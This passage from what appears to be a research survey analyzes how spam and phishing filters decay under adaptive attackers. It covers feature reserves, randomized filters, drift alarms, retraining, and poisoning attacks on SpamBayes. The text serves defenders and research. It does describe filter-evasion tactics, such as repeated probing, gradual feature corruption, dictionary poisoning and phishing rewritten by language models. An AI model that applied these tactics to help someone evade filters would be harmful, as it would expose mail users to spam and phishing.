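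Xu and colleagues compared the system with a conventional classifier based on direct behavior, using accounts that had already passed several checks. At 95% precision (95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive), the new system caught half of the abusive accounts. The conventional classifier could not reach that precision. The two differed in their training as well as their features, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

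For a month, staff checked samples of the accounts that the system flagged in production, and precision never fell below 97%. Abusive accounts averaged 3.8% of active accounts that month, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without the system. The system's effect showed no sign of shrinking. Before the system launched, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours, but it had no reports of attackers adapting to this one.

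This is some of the best evidence that features that are hard to change last longer, but the published measurements cover only one month of the system's more than two years in operation. Facebook also retrained the system regularly, so its stability does not show how long one version would last without retraining. Fake accounts could control many of the features by befriending one another, though Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated group would look suspicious and that a group connected to real accounts would pick up data from them. The system also has less evidence about accounts with few connections.

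The 20,000 features all describe the same surroundings, so an attacker who could move to a convincing new network of friends would change thousands of them at once. They are effective because that move is hard to make. A mail provider could calculate comparable features from the other mail a server sends or the other messages that contain the same link. Facebook had earlier preferred network features to text for a similar reason, since text is easier for attackers to change.

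### When a language model rewrites the message

A language model can make a spammer's easiest changes even easier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of phishing written with language models, that a model can change vocabulary, style and methods of persuasion at the same time. They cite a study in which personalized phishing took 96% less time to produce with a model than by hand. If one instruction can rewrite the whole text, a filter's hundreds of word features may offer no more protection than a single feature.

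Suppose seven of filter B's ten features come from the wording and the other three from the link, the sending network and the payment route. A spammer who corrupts one wording feature every three weeks takes 21 weeks to get through. If a language model removes all seven in one rewrite, the score falls from 10 to 3 and the filter fails immediately.

Much of the evidence seems to survive a simple rewrite. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from an earlier study in which a language model rephrased phishing emails, either from an instruction alone or with a few examples to follow.

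| Detector | Accuracy on original emails | Loss after rewriting from an instruction | Loss after rewriting with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.2% | 5.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |

A support vector machine lost 9 points of accuracy when the rewriting model had examples. These losses are substantial, but a filter that had lost all its word features would have done much worse. Accuracy can also understate the damage. If half of the test mail was legitimate and unaltered, a 9-point loss means the detector missed an additional 18% of the phishing.

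The result also depends heavily on how the rewriting is done, so a detector's success against one kind of rewriting is weak evidence that it will succeed against another. Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors, including SpamAssassin, without retraining them, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and guessing scores about 0. A detector called ScamLLM scored 0.57 on messages from one rewriting procedure and 0.01 on messages from another. SecureNet, another detector, scored 0.74 and 0.46 on the same two sets. The language model mattered too. When different models generated messages through the same process, SecureNet scored 0.64 on those from a Llama model and 0.19 on those from Claude.

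Other results are more favorable to ordinary filters. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes a system that corrects spelling and separates joined words before classification. It reports 94.3% accuracy in conditions meant to resemble deployment, and good resistance to phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. Spelling correction can undo "che4p" but not a fluent paraphrase, so any resistance to paraphrases must come from what the classifiers learned. Thapa and colleagues also describe an experiment by Greco and colleagues in which logistic regression detected machine-written phishing with 99% accuracy.

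Such success may occur because machine-written messages share a recognizable style. This advantage would be fragile, because people also use language models for legitimate mail, and Chen and colleagues warn that the same features occur in harmless messages. The request may be more durable evidence, because a phishing message still has to persuade someone to click, pay or reveal a password. Chen and colleagues describe a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that looked for such persuasion. It was trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail, but the cues it used also worked on machine-written messages. Real invoices and security notices contain similar requests, however, so these cues alone would probably cause false positives.

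A spammer who rewrites the text still has to buy, rent or steal any new domain, sending network or way to collect money, although some avoid part of the cost by linking to pages on well-known sites. To measure how much these features help a detector, researchers need rewritten messages that come with technical data. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) provides 23,100 machine-written variants of real emails with links, sender details and information about attachments, so a detector can be tested on the text alone and then on the text and technical data together.

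The operator of filter B could respond by moving weight from the wording to the features that cost more to change. Suppose the seven word features together contribute 4 points, and the link, sending network and payment route contribute 2 points each. Unaltered spam still scores 10. Rewriting all the wording now lowers the score to 6, and the spammer must also replace two of the three expensive features to get below 4. The weights are less even than before, but the filter is harder to evade. However, any two of the expensive features are now enough to block a message, so the operator has to be sure that they rarely occur together in legitimate mail.

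## Whether to use every feature at once or hold some back

Robust training, voting and features that are hard to change all make the deployed filter use more of the available evidence. Sethi and colleagues object that this makes the filter's eventual failure worse. To get past a filter that uses every feature, a spammer has to imitate legitimate mail on all of them. The resulting spam is hard to notice, and the operator has no unused features left for retraining. Sethi and colleagues propose keeping some good features out of the filter until the operator needs them.

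### When an evasion leaves nothing to retrain on

Their smallest example has two binary features, each of which is 1 if a message looks legitimate in that respect and 0 if it looks like spam. Legitimate mail in the training data is (1, 1) and spam is (0, 0). The filter accepts a message if either feature is 1, so a spammer can get through with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The operator can block (1, 0) by retraining the filter to require the second feature, or (0, 1) by retraining it to require the first. But no filter that uses only these features can block (1, 1) without also blocking legitimate mail. If the spammer picks one of the three at random, the operator can therefore recover two times out of three.

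Kantchelian and colleagues call the unrecoverable case data nullification. The spam matches legitimate mail on every available feature, so retraining on those features cannot separate the two. The operator has to develop new features and collect new training data, which takes longer than retraining. If the filter had required both features from the start, only spam at (1, 1) would have passed, so every successful evasion would have caused data nullification.

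Filter B offers the same choice. Spam gets past it after seven deletions and still has three features, which a retrained filter can use if they rarely occur together in legitimate mail. A stricter filter that blocked any message with even one of the ten features would last until the tenth deletion, but the spam would then have none left. (It would also block far more legitimate mail.)

Sethi and colleagues extend the example to N features, with an attacker who tries random combinations until the filter accepts one. The table gives the chance that a random attempt succeeds and the chance that a successful one matches legitimate mail on all N features.

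| The filter accepts a message if | Chance of success | Chance that a success is a nullification | Both chances for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular feature looks legitimate | 1/2 | 1/2^(N−1) | 1 in 2; 1 in 512 |
| Most features do | About 1/2 | About 1/2^(N−1) | 1 in 2.7; 1 in 386 |
| All features do | 1/2^N | 1 | 1 in 1,024; certain |
| At least one feature does | 1 − 1/2^N | 1/(2^N − 1) | 1,023 in 1,024; 1 in 1,023 |
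| All features in a randomly chosen half do | 1/2^(N/2) | 1/2^(N/2) | 1 in 32; 1 in 32 |

Multiplying the two chances gives 1/2^N in every row, so each attempt is equally likely to produce a perfect imitation however strict the filter is. A strict filter removes the easier successes at which the attacker would otherwise have stopped. With ten features, the attacker needs two attempts on average if the filter checks one feature and 1,024 if it checks them all, so checking them all makes the filter last much longer but makes its failure much harder to repair.

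Redundancy also fares better in the table than the objection suggests. Robust training and voting do not require every feature to look legitimate. A random attempt succeeds about as often against a majority vote as against a filter with a single feature, and the success reveals about as little.

### What a patient attacker can learn

The case against voting depends on a more capable attacker. Sethi and colleagues simulated one who sends test examples and generates new attacks from the ones the filter accepts. In a stronger version, the attacker also trains a group of classifiers on the filter's answers and discards any accepted example on which they disagree, leaving examples that look legitimate by almost any measure.

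To measure how complete the imitation was, they trained 50 linear SVMs on the defender's original data, each using a random half of the features. An attack that imitates only some features splits the SVMs' votes, so they counted the share of successful attacks on which no more than three quarters of the SVMs agreed. When this share is high, an operator has a better chance of noticing the attack without labels and finding features for retraining.

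Against a vote among SVMs, the stronger attack reduced the share of split votes from 62% to 19% on a set of phishing web pages, and by an average of 38 percentage points across five data sets. Nearly all the attacks got past the filter. More generally, *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if an operator can efficiently learn a type of filter from labeled mail, a spammer who collects enough of the filter's decisions can efficiently learn to reproduce it.

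Sethi and colleagues also tested a strict filter, which accepted only examples close to the legitimate training data. On artificial data with ten features, 4% of attacks got past it, compared with 99% for an ordinary filter. On recordings of mouse movements, which websites can use to tell people from bots, the strict filter reduced the success rate only from 99% to 88%. None of the successful attacks on the strict filter split the votes. The strict filter was too inaccurate to test on the other data sets, and inaccuracy would probably also be a problem for email, because legitimate mail varies so much.

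### Holding half the features in reserve

An attacker cannot learn a feature's importance by probing a filter whose decisions don't depend on it. Sethi and colleagues therefore removed a random half of the features from the voting filter and repeated the stronger attack. The table shows the filter's accuracy before the attack, the share of successful attacks with split votes, and the share of attacks that a classifier trained only on the removed features would have caught.

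| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half of them | Split votes, all features | Split votes, half of them | Caught by the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 35% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 19% | 56% | 53% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 22% | 65% | 68% |
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 16% | 52% | 68% |

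About 99% of attacks got through with or without the reserve, but the reserve left the defender with more evidence afterward. The share of attacks on which the votes split was 28 percentage points higher on average, and the reserve features alone caught between a third and two thirds of the attacks.

These figures are encouraging but indirect, because Sethi and colleagues did not retrain a filter after the attack. They measured how much evidence survived, but not how well or how quickly the defender recovered. On two of the data sets, the reserve missed about two thirds of the attacks, even though the attacker could learn nothing about it by probing. None of the data came from email. Sethi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but the error rate on the digits 1 and 7 rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, and an increase of that size in blocked legitimate mail would be intolerable.

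### A spammer who starts from one message

The simulated attacker accepts any example that gets past the filter, but a spammer's message must still advertise a product. Cutwail's customers, for example, could start from a fixed advertisement and edit it only until it got through. A spammer who does this leaves many features intact even if the filter uses all of them, so holding some back helps much less than it does in the simulation.

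Suppose the operator of filter B deploys only features 1 to 7, keeps features 8 to 10 in reserve, and leaves the threshold at 4 so that false positives do not rise. Spam starts with a score of 7 and gets through after four deletions. If spammers delete one feature every three weeks, the filter fails in week 12 instead of week 21. At that point the spam still has three of the deployed features and all three reserve features. If the operator adds the reserve features immediately, the spam scores 6 and gets through again after three more deletions, in week 21.

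The reserve therefore adds nothing to the total lifetime. It only splits the same 21 weeks into two parts, with a failure in between. A reserve does help if the spammer imitates legitimate mail on every feature that affects the filter's decisions. The operator of the full filter then has no features left, while the operator with a reserve still has three.

Real spammers probably fall somewhere between these two. *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (Colbaugh, Glass and Zage, 2013) tracked the five most significant features in each of six collections of spam, phishing and malware. In 28 of the 30 cases, the feature's value in malicious examples moved toward its value in harmless ones. Attackers as a group therefore become more like legitimate users on many features at once, though they may not fully match them.

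People editing a single message also change more than they need to. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) paid 265 people to edit spam and phishing messages to get them past a naive Bayes filter, and paid them more for staying close to the original. From one attempt to the next, they typically deleted about 20% of the words and often added more than 40%. They had only 20 attempts per message, which encouraged larger changes than a spammer with thousands of test messages would need.

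The same experiment gives some idea of how much leaving features out would weaken a filter. In the version with a slightly unreliable filter, covering another 10% of a message's words with features roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. Ke and colleagues used only ten original messages, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. But the result agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's finding that filters with few features are easier to evade.

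### Keeping a reserve secret and useful

A reserve works only while spammers don't know which features are in it. This seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the adversary knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues reply that, under their design, the attacker knows the reserved features exist but wrongly concludes from probing that they don't matter.

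That reply assumes the spammer has no other source of information. Anyone with a collection of spam and legitimate mail can train a filter and see which features are informative, including any that an operator has held back. Zhang and colleagues' simulated spammer needed only 500 messages to train a useful imitation of the filter. A spammer who suspects a reserve could therefore imitate legitimate mail on every feature that looks informative, whether or not the current filter uses it. The reserve still helps, because imitating all those features takes more work than stopping at the first success.

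Using reserve features to block messages also exposes them, because spammers can then find them by probing. The operator can use them more discreetly to watch for changes in accepted mail, but they protect no one until the operator adds them to the filter. The operator then needs a new reserve.

Features can lose their value while they are held in reserve, unlike Campbell and colleagues' spare machine part, which did not wear out while it was switched off. A spammer usually sends the same campaign to several mail providers, and another provider's filter may be using the features that this one has held back. If features last a year on average, whether or not the operator's filter uses them, each reserve feature has a 21% chance of becoming useless within 12 weeks.

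Holding back a random half of the features, as in the experiments, is also risky, because deployed and reserve features may share a cause and disappear together. A better reserve would consist of features that depend on a different choice by the spammer than the deployed ones do, such as the choice of mailing program or sending network. But these features also tend to last longest in a deployed filter, so holding them back gives up the most protection.

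### Switching between filters at random

An operator can also use all the features, but only some of them on any one message. *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2012) describes a moving-target defense in which the operator divides the features into subsets, trains a classifier on each, and switches between the classifiers at random. A spammer then doesn't know which one will classify the next message.

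Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer tried this on 2,000 old messages, using the 20 composite features from their study of spam over time. They compared a filter that used all 20 with a pair of filters that used ten each, and calculated which shift in the features would most damage each design.

| | Accuracy, unaltered mail | Accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
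| Random switching, 10 features each | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Switching reduced the error rate under attack from about 34% to 13%, but raised it on unaltered mail from 1.6% to 3.8%. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it covers one pair of filters and one model of the attacker.

Hiding which filter is in use can protect it even if the spammer knows all the possibilities. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) give the example of a spammer who gains 5 units from a delivered message. The operator uses one of two filters with equal probability. Evading the first costs 3 units, and evading both costs 6. A spammer who knows that the first filter is in use can evade it for a profit of 2. A spammer who doesn't know which is in use loses 0.5 units on average by evading only the first, because the message gets through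 half the time, and loses 1 unit by evading both. The spammer therefore sends the message unaltered, and the filter blocks it.

A test of the idea used 619 SpamAssassin rules and a 2007 collection of about 75,000 messages. The simulated operator picked at random from 100 sets of weights, each trained on a different sample of 1,000 messages. The spammer knew all 100 sets and could lower any rule's score, with a penalty equal to the number of points removed. Without an attack, the filters missed 0.97% of spam on average. Under attack, they missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use and 11.21% when the spammer did not. The spammer had only one move and the operator never retrained, so the test does not measure how long the benefit would last. The filters also blocked 0.69% of legitimate mail, compared with 0.15% for SpamAssassin's default weights.

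Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let the attacker choose at random too. They report a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms than existing secure classifiers on spam, malware and handwritten digits, including against attacks they had not designed the filter for.

Random decisions also confuse human attackers. In half of the tasks in their experiment, Ke and colleagues reversed 10% of the filter's decisions. The filter blocked 82% of attempts in these tasks, compared with 77% when none were reversed. If participants had submitted equally good messages in both conditions, the reversals would have lowered the share blocked to about 72%, because most of the reversed decisions would have been blocks. The participants therefore learned much less about the filter. But an operator could not use this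 method, because it would also reverse the decision on one legitimate message in ten.

### When switching does not help

A spammer can defeat random decisions by repeating the test. In another of Sethi and colleagues' experiments, the filter accepted each example with a probability equal to the share of its classifiers that voted to accept it, which is equivalent to picking one classifier at random each time. The randomness made a naive attacker about 23% less successful. A better-informed attacker sent every test example five times and kept only those that passed each time. An example that half of the classifiers accept has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five times, so nearly all the examples the attacker kept were ones that most classifiers accepted. Attacks based on them were only about 5% less successful than attacks on the same kind of filter without randomness. Switching between classifiers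 slows the attacker's learning, but it doesn't keep any features out of reach, as holding some in reserve does.

Switching also achieves little if the classifiers are too similar. Vorobeychik and Li consider an operator who uses filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 otherwise. The filters disagree on a share Δ of messages. A spammer who prepares a message to evade filter 1 always succeeds when that filter is in use, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when filter 2 is. The overall chance is

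p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ

If the operator uses filter 1 with probability p, and the two filters disagree on a fraction Δ of messages, a message prepared for filter 2 gets through with probability 1 − pΔ. The spammer will target whichever filter the operator uses more, so the operator does best to use each half the time, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Switching helps little when both filters are good, because good filters seldom disagree. If each makes errors on 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, and switching lowers the attack's success rate to 98% at best.

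In experiments with Enron mail, Vorobeychik and Li divided the features between two filters and found that switching between them made the pair harder to imitate. The advantage shrank as they trained the filters on more messages, because the two made more similar decisions. A large mail provider, with plenty of training data, would benefit least from switching.

Their formula may understate the benefit when the filters use separate features, because it measures disagreement on unaltered mail. Two filters could agree on every unaltered message, which makes Δ zero, but one could still block a message that a spammer had edited to evade the other.

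For attacks that do not exploit one filter's particular weaknesses, Vorobeychik and Li usually advise against switching. In their simplest model, the attack causes errors on a share f of messages whichever filter is in use, and the total error is

f + (1 − f) × average error of the filters in use

The operator can reduce only the second term, by always using the more accurate filter. If f is 30% and the filters' own error rates are 2% and 4%, always using the better filter gives a total of 31.4%, and switching equally between the two gives 32.1%. Vorobeychik and Li think spam tends toward this case, while phishing aimed at a particular person is closer to the earlier one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), by contrast, concludes that the defender must randomize, but only among a few simple filters that set different limits on how much an attacker could gain.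 The advice depends on how the model represents the attacker's choices.

Spammers who send in bulk also don't need every copy to arrive. Suppose the operator splits filter B's features into two groups, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, and switches between two filters, each of which blocks a message with at least two of the five features in its group. Deleting four features from one group gets half of the copies through, and deleting four from each group gets them all through. With one deletion every three weeks, half of the spam could arrive from week 12 and all of it from week 24. Filter B would have blocked everything until week 21, so switching delays complete evasion by three weeks but could let half of the spam through during the nine weeks from week 12 to week 21.

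## Noticing the decay and retraining the filter

The response time is how long an operator takes to notice that a filter is decaying, collect and label new mail, retrain the filter, check it for false positives, and deploy it. Most of that time goes to waiting for mail and for people's decisions rather than to computing.

| Step | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|
| Alarm | A small change looks like ordinary variation until enough mail has arrived |
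| Collection | The operator needs many examples of the altered spam, and legitimate mail from the same period |
| Labelling | People have to read messages and decide what they are |
| Retraining | The operator has to choose settings and screen out harmful training messages |
| False-positive check | Errors are so rare that measuring them takes thousands of legitimate messages |
| Deployment | A careful operator switches a few users at a time |

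The legitimate mail has to be recent too. Otherwise, a filter may learn to recognize new messages instead of spam, as Martins da Cruz and Cormack found with aged mail.

### Watching the margin instead of the mistakes

A robust filter's first losses are hard to notice because its decisions stay correct while its margin shrinks. Filter B is equivalent to a vote among ten classifiers that use one feature each, and it blocks a message if at least four of them vote "spam". The table shows how it changes as spammers corrupt one feature every three weeks. Agreement is the share of classifier pairs that give a spam message the same label.

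| Week | Features lost | Margin | Agreement | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 100% | None |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 80% | None |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 64% | None |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 53% | None |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 44% | None |
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 47% | None |
| 21 | 7 | −1 | 53% | All |

The margin falls with every feature lost, so the operator gets the first warning in week 3, 18 weeks before any spam gets through. Measuring the margin requires knowing which messages are spam, but the filter's own decisions are good enough labels while it still works. The operator can also see which feature is disappearing by counting how many blocked messages contain each one.

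The average margin of blocked mail can mislead, however, because it excludes spam that gets through. Suppose half of the spam has lost seven features and the other half none. Filter B delivers the first half, and the spam it still blocks has an average margin of 6, the same as on the first day. The operator therefore also needs reports from users or a sample of delivered mail.

Measuring agreement between the classifiers requires no labels. Agreement falls fastest at the beginning, because the first classifier to fail disagrees with the other nine. But it stops falling once half the classifiers have failed, then rises as more of them make the same mistake. An operator who first measured it in week 21 would get the same 53% as in week 9. The change is also smaller in a normal mail stream. If half the mail is legitimate and the classifiers all agree on it, the first failure lowers overall agreement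 only from 100% to 90%.

Neither measure detects spam that imitates legitimate mail on every feature, since all the classifiers then agree that it is legitimate.

### Retraining when classifiers stop agreeing

Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, used falling agreement to decide when to retrain. They worked on spam blogs, which combine copied text with advertisements or with links that raise other sites in search results. They trained their classifiers on 1,400 blogs collected in 2005 and tested them on 1,500 from 2006. Half of each collection was spam.

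For each pair of classifiers i and j, they calculated the mutual agreement on n blogs:

MAᵢⱼ = (number of blogs to which i and j give the same label) / n

The first experiment used two classifiers, one for a blog's text and one for its HTML tags. They agreed on 76% of the 2005 blogs but only 69.5% of the 2006 blogs. The program checked their agreement after every 100 blogs and retrained both if agreement had fallen below 95% of its original value, or about 72%. It retrained 1.2 times on average, compared with 14 times on a fixed schedule, and agreement stayed above its original level.

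The second experiment used five classifiers, based on words, character sequences, outgoing links, the text of links, and HTML tags. Chinavle and colleagues left out two other kinds of feature because these resembled the words too closely to add much diversity. The program retrained either every classifier in a pair whose agreement had fallen too far, or only the one that appeared in the most such pairs. It used the ensemble's own decisions as training labels, so nobody had to label anything. The researchers repeated the experiment with the true labels for comparison.

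| Classifiers retrained | Retrainings | Accuracy, ensemble's labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| The one in the most weak pairs | About 7 | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| All those in weak pairs | 15 to 18 | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| All, after every check | 65 | 95.1% | 96.4% |

Retraining only the weakest classifier avoided about 90% of the retrainings and, with the ensemble's labels, barely reduced accuracy. This works because a spammer is unlikely to change all kinds of features at once, so the classifiers that still work can label the messages used to retrain the one that has failed. The ensemble's labels become dangerous once most of the classifiers miss a kind of spam, because the program then labels it legitimate and trains all of them to accept it.

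The test was also easier than gradual decay. Chinavle and colleagues presented the 2006 blogs in random order, so the whole year's change arrived at once, and a few retrainings may have been enough to handle it. The two collections came from different sources, and the 2005 spam had already passed a search engine's filters, which probably made it harder to recognize. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore be due to the change of source, and some of the gain from retraining may be due to the 2006 data being easier. The paper reports overall accuracy but not how many legitimate blogs the classifiers rejected.

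### Alarms in malware detection

Malware researchers have tested such alarms more recently. A malicious program has to keep running after every change, so the rates at which malware detectors decay do not carry over to spam filters. But the operator has the same choice between retraining on a schedule and waiting for an alarm.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments on Android malware dated between 2005 and 2020. In each one, a classifier had to distinguish a malware family that changed over time from another family. They sorted the changing family by date into batches of 50 files and compared three policies: never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only after an alarm.

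They tried three alarms. The first uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the files in one batch, and goes off if the ratio of files outside to files inside changes too much in a later batch. The second sorts the files of two neighboring batches into clusters and goes off when the clusters become much more or less distinct. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The table gives averages for a neural network, the most accurate of four learning methods when retrained on every batch. Each alarm uses a typical setting from among those with the best trade-offs.

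| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After a maximum mean discrepancy alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| On every batch | 96.7% | None |

The alarms recovered most of the lost accuracy with less than half the retraining. Even with the best alarm, the classifier made about 50% more errors than with constant retraining, though Berruz Chungata and colleagues call the results comparable.

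An operator should expect worse results than the study reports. The experiments never required a classifier to separate malware from harmless software. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test files, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound on performance, and ran the alarms only on files already known to belong to the changing family. Each new classifier learned from the first 30 files of a batch and then classified the other 20, so the labels and the replacement classifier were ready almost at once. The study therefore shows how much retraining an alarm can save, but not how long users would be exposed while people labelled new files.

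The alarm can also take days to detect a shift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares several alarms on shifts of different sizes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of old and new values, detected the largest shift 90% of the time, after two days on average. It detected the smallest shift 30% of the time, after more than seven days. The population stability index, another common measure, detected the smallest shift 40% of the time, in about five days, but averaged 1.6 false alarms, compared with 0.2 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Maximum mean discrepancy detected no shifts of any size, though it had worked nearly as well as the other alarms on Android malware. An operator therefore has to test an alarm on old data from the same mail system before relying on it.

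Attackers can also target the alarm, for example by changing their spam slowly enough not to set it off or by triggering it when nothing important has changed.

### Collecting and labelling the new mail

Labelled spam usually comes from users' reports, which cover only the spam that reaches an inbox. A redundant filter still blocks spam after spammers corrupt the first few features, so those changes produce hardly any reports. To start retraining early, the operator has to have people check a sample of blocked mail, along with enough delivered mail to represent what users want to receive.

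Disagreement among classifiers can show which messages a person should check. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, had an ensemble return "uncertain" when too many of its members disagreed. They tested this on PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files by a vote among many decision trees. The trees agreed strongly about the vast majority of more than 100,000 documents from a real network. But most attempts to evade the detector, including nine kinds of attack from two earlier studies, produced an uncertain result. The ensemble could separate these cases mainly because each tree used a different random selection of features.

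Chinavle and colleagues treated the majority's decision as the truth, whereas Smutz and Stavrou looked for files on which the majority vote was unreliable. A program could combine the two approaches by accepting the majority's label when agreement is strong and sending uncertain messages to people. It would still mislabel spam that nearly every classifier mistakes for legitimate mail.

Kantchelian and colleagues proposed training a separate classifier for each family of malware, so that a change in one family does not affect detection of the others. A mail operator could do the same for large spam campaigns. When one campaign changed its template, the operator would need new labels only for that campaign and would retrain only its classifier. A campaign that resembled none of the existing ones would need a new classifier, and a more general filter would have to handle its messages until that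 classifier was trained.

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted a retrained system to respond reliably to each important correction. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss, so it may leave a newly labelled message misclassified if correcting it would raise the loss on other messages. They added lists of known bad and known good files around the learned classifier so that the system could not repeat a known mistake. Designers often avoid fitting every example exactly, because doing so may make the classifier less accurate on new data and because some labels are wrong. Both are good reasons to reserve such lists for labels that someone has checked carefully.

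### When spammers supply the training mail

Kantchelian and colleagues also use the term "adversarial drift" for changes that make later evasion easier. Retraining gives spammers a chance to make such changes, because they send some of the mail the new filter learns from.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter. It assumes that an organization retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its users have received. It also assumes that the attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and that the organization always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

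In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, which is essentially

p / (p + q)

where p is the share of spam messages that contain the word and q is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, which counts strongly in a message's favor. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain every common word, "meeting" occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages. Its score rises to 0.68, and the word now counts as evidence of spam.

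The attacker does best to include as many words as possible, since adding a word to an attack message doesn't reduce the message's effect on the other words. Nelson and colleagues tried a list of 98,568 words from an English dictionary and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. An attacker who used it and controlled 1% of the training messages caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Users would probably turn off such a filter and then receive all the spam. But the attack messages are conspicuously long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training mail combined.

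A focused attack needs less text because it targets a single expected message. For example, a company trying to suppress a competitor's bid could send spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees. In a test with 300 attack messages and an original training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time.

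Nelson and colleagues tested two defenses. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures the effect of each message before admitting it to the training set:

1. Train one filter on 20 known messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
2. Compare their decisions on 50 other messages.
3. Repeat this with five random selections and average the results.
4. Reject the candidate if it causes too many additional errors.

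Every kind of dictionary message reduced the number of correct decisions on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A limit between those values caught all the dictionary attacks and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not identify focused attacks, because the message they are meant to block has not yet arrived and so is not among the 50 test messages.

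The second defense adjusts the filter's thresholds after training. SpamBayes has two, and it labels a message "unsure" if the score falls between them. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the order of the scores may still distinguish the two. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to set new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages.

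These results are a reason not to retrain as often as possible. An operator who retrains every week admits new training mail 52 times a year and has little time to screen it. If a redundant filter needs replacing only every 21 weeks, the spammer has two or three chances a year to get mail into the training set, and the operator has more time to check each batch.

### Retraining without becoming easier to evade

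The earlier calculation of exposure assumed that every replacement would be as hard to evade as the original, but ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this. If the operator of filter B collects the altered spam and retrains as usual, the new filter may, like filter A, put most of its weight on the one feature that currently works best. It would then catch all the new spam but be easier to evade than the original.

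Recent work on Android malware shows that this is a practical problem. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an attack program that learns which harmless pieces of code to add to a malicious app and when to test the result against a detector. Using only the detectors' verdicts, it succeeded in an average of 78.8% of its attacks against seven detectors. The researchers then trained detectors on a version of these attacks that had full access to the detector, which reduced the success rates of two such attack methods to less than 17%.

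When they updated these hardened detectors with newly labelled apps, accuracy on current malware recovered but resistance to evasion declined. Their own update method, which combined the two kinds of training, preserved both. Accuracy on current malware and resistance to evasion are therefore largely separate properties, and an operator has to measure both before deployment. The hardening also became less effective when attackers gained new ways to change an app. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which covers more than a decade of Android apps, describes the interaction between the two properties as insufficiently characterized.

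One way to restore a mail filter's robustness is to include simulated evasions whenever it is retrained. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure that works with any learning method:

1. Train a filter on the available mail.
2. For each original spam message, compute how a spammer would alter it to get past this filter.
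3. Add the altered messages to the training set, labeled as spam.
4. Repeat until the simulation produces no new messages.

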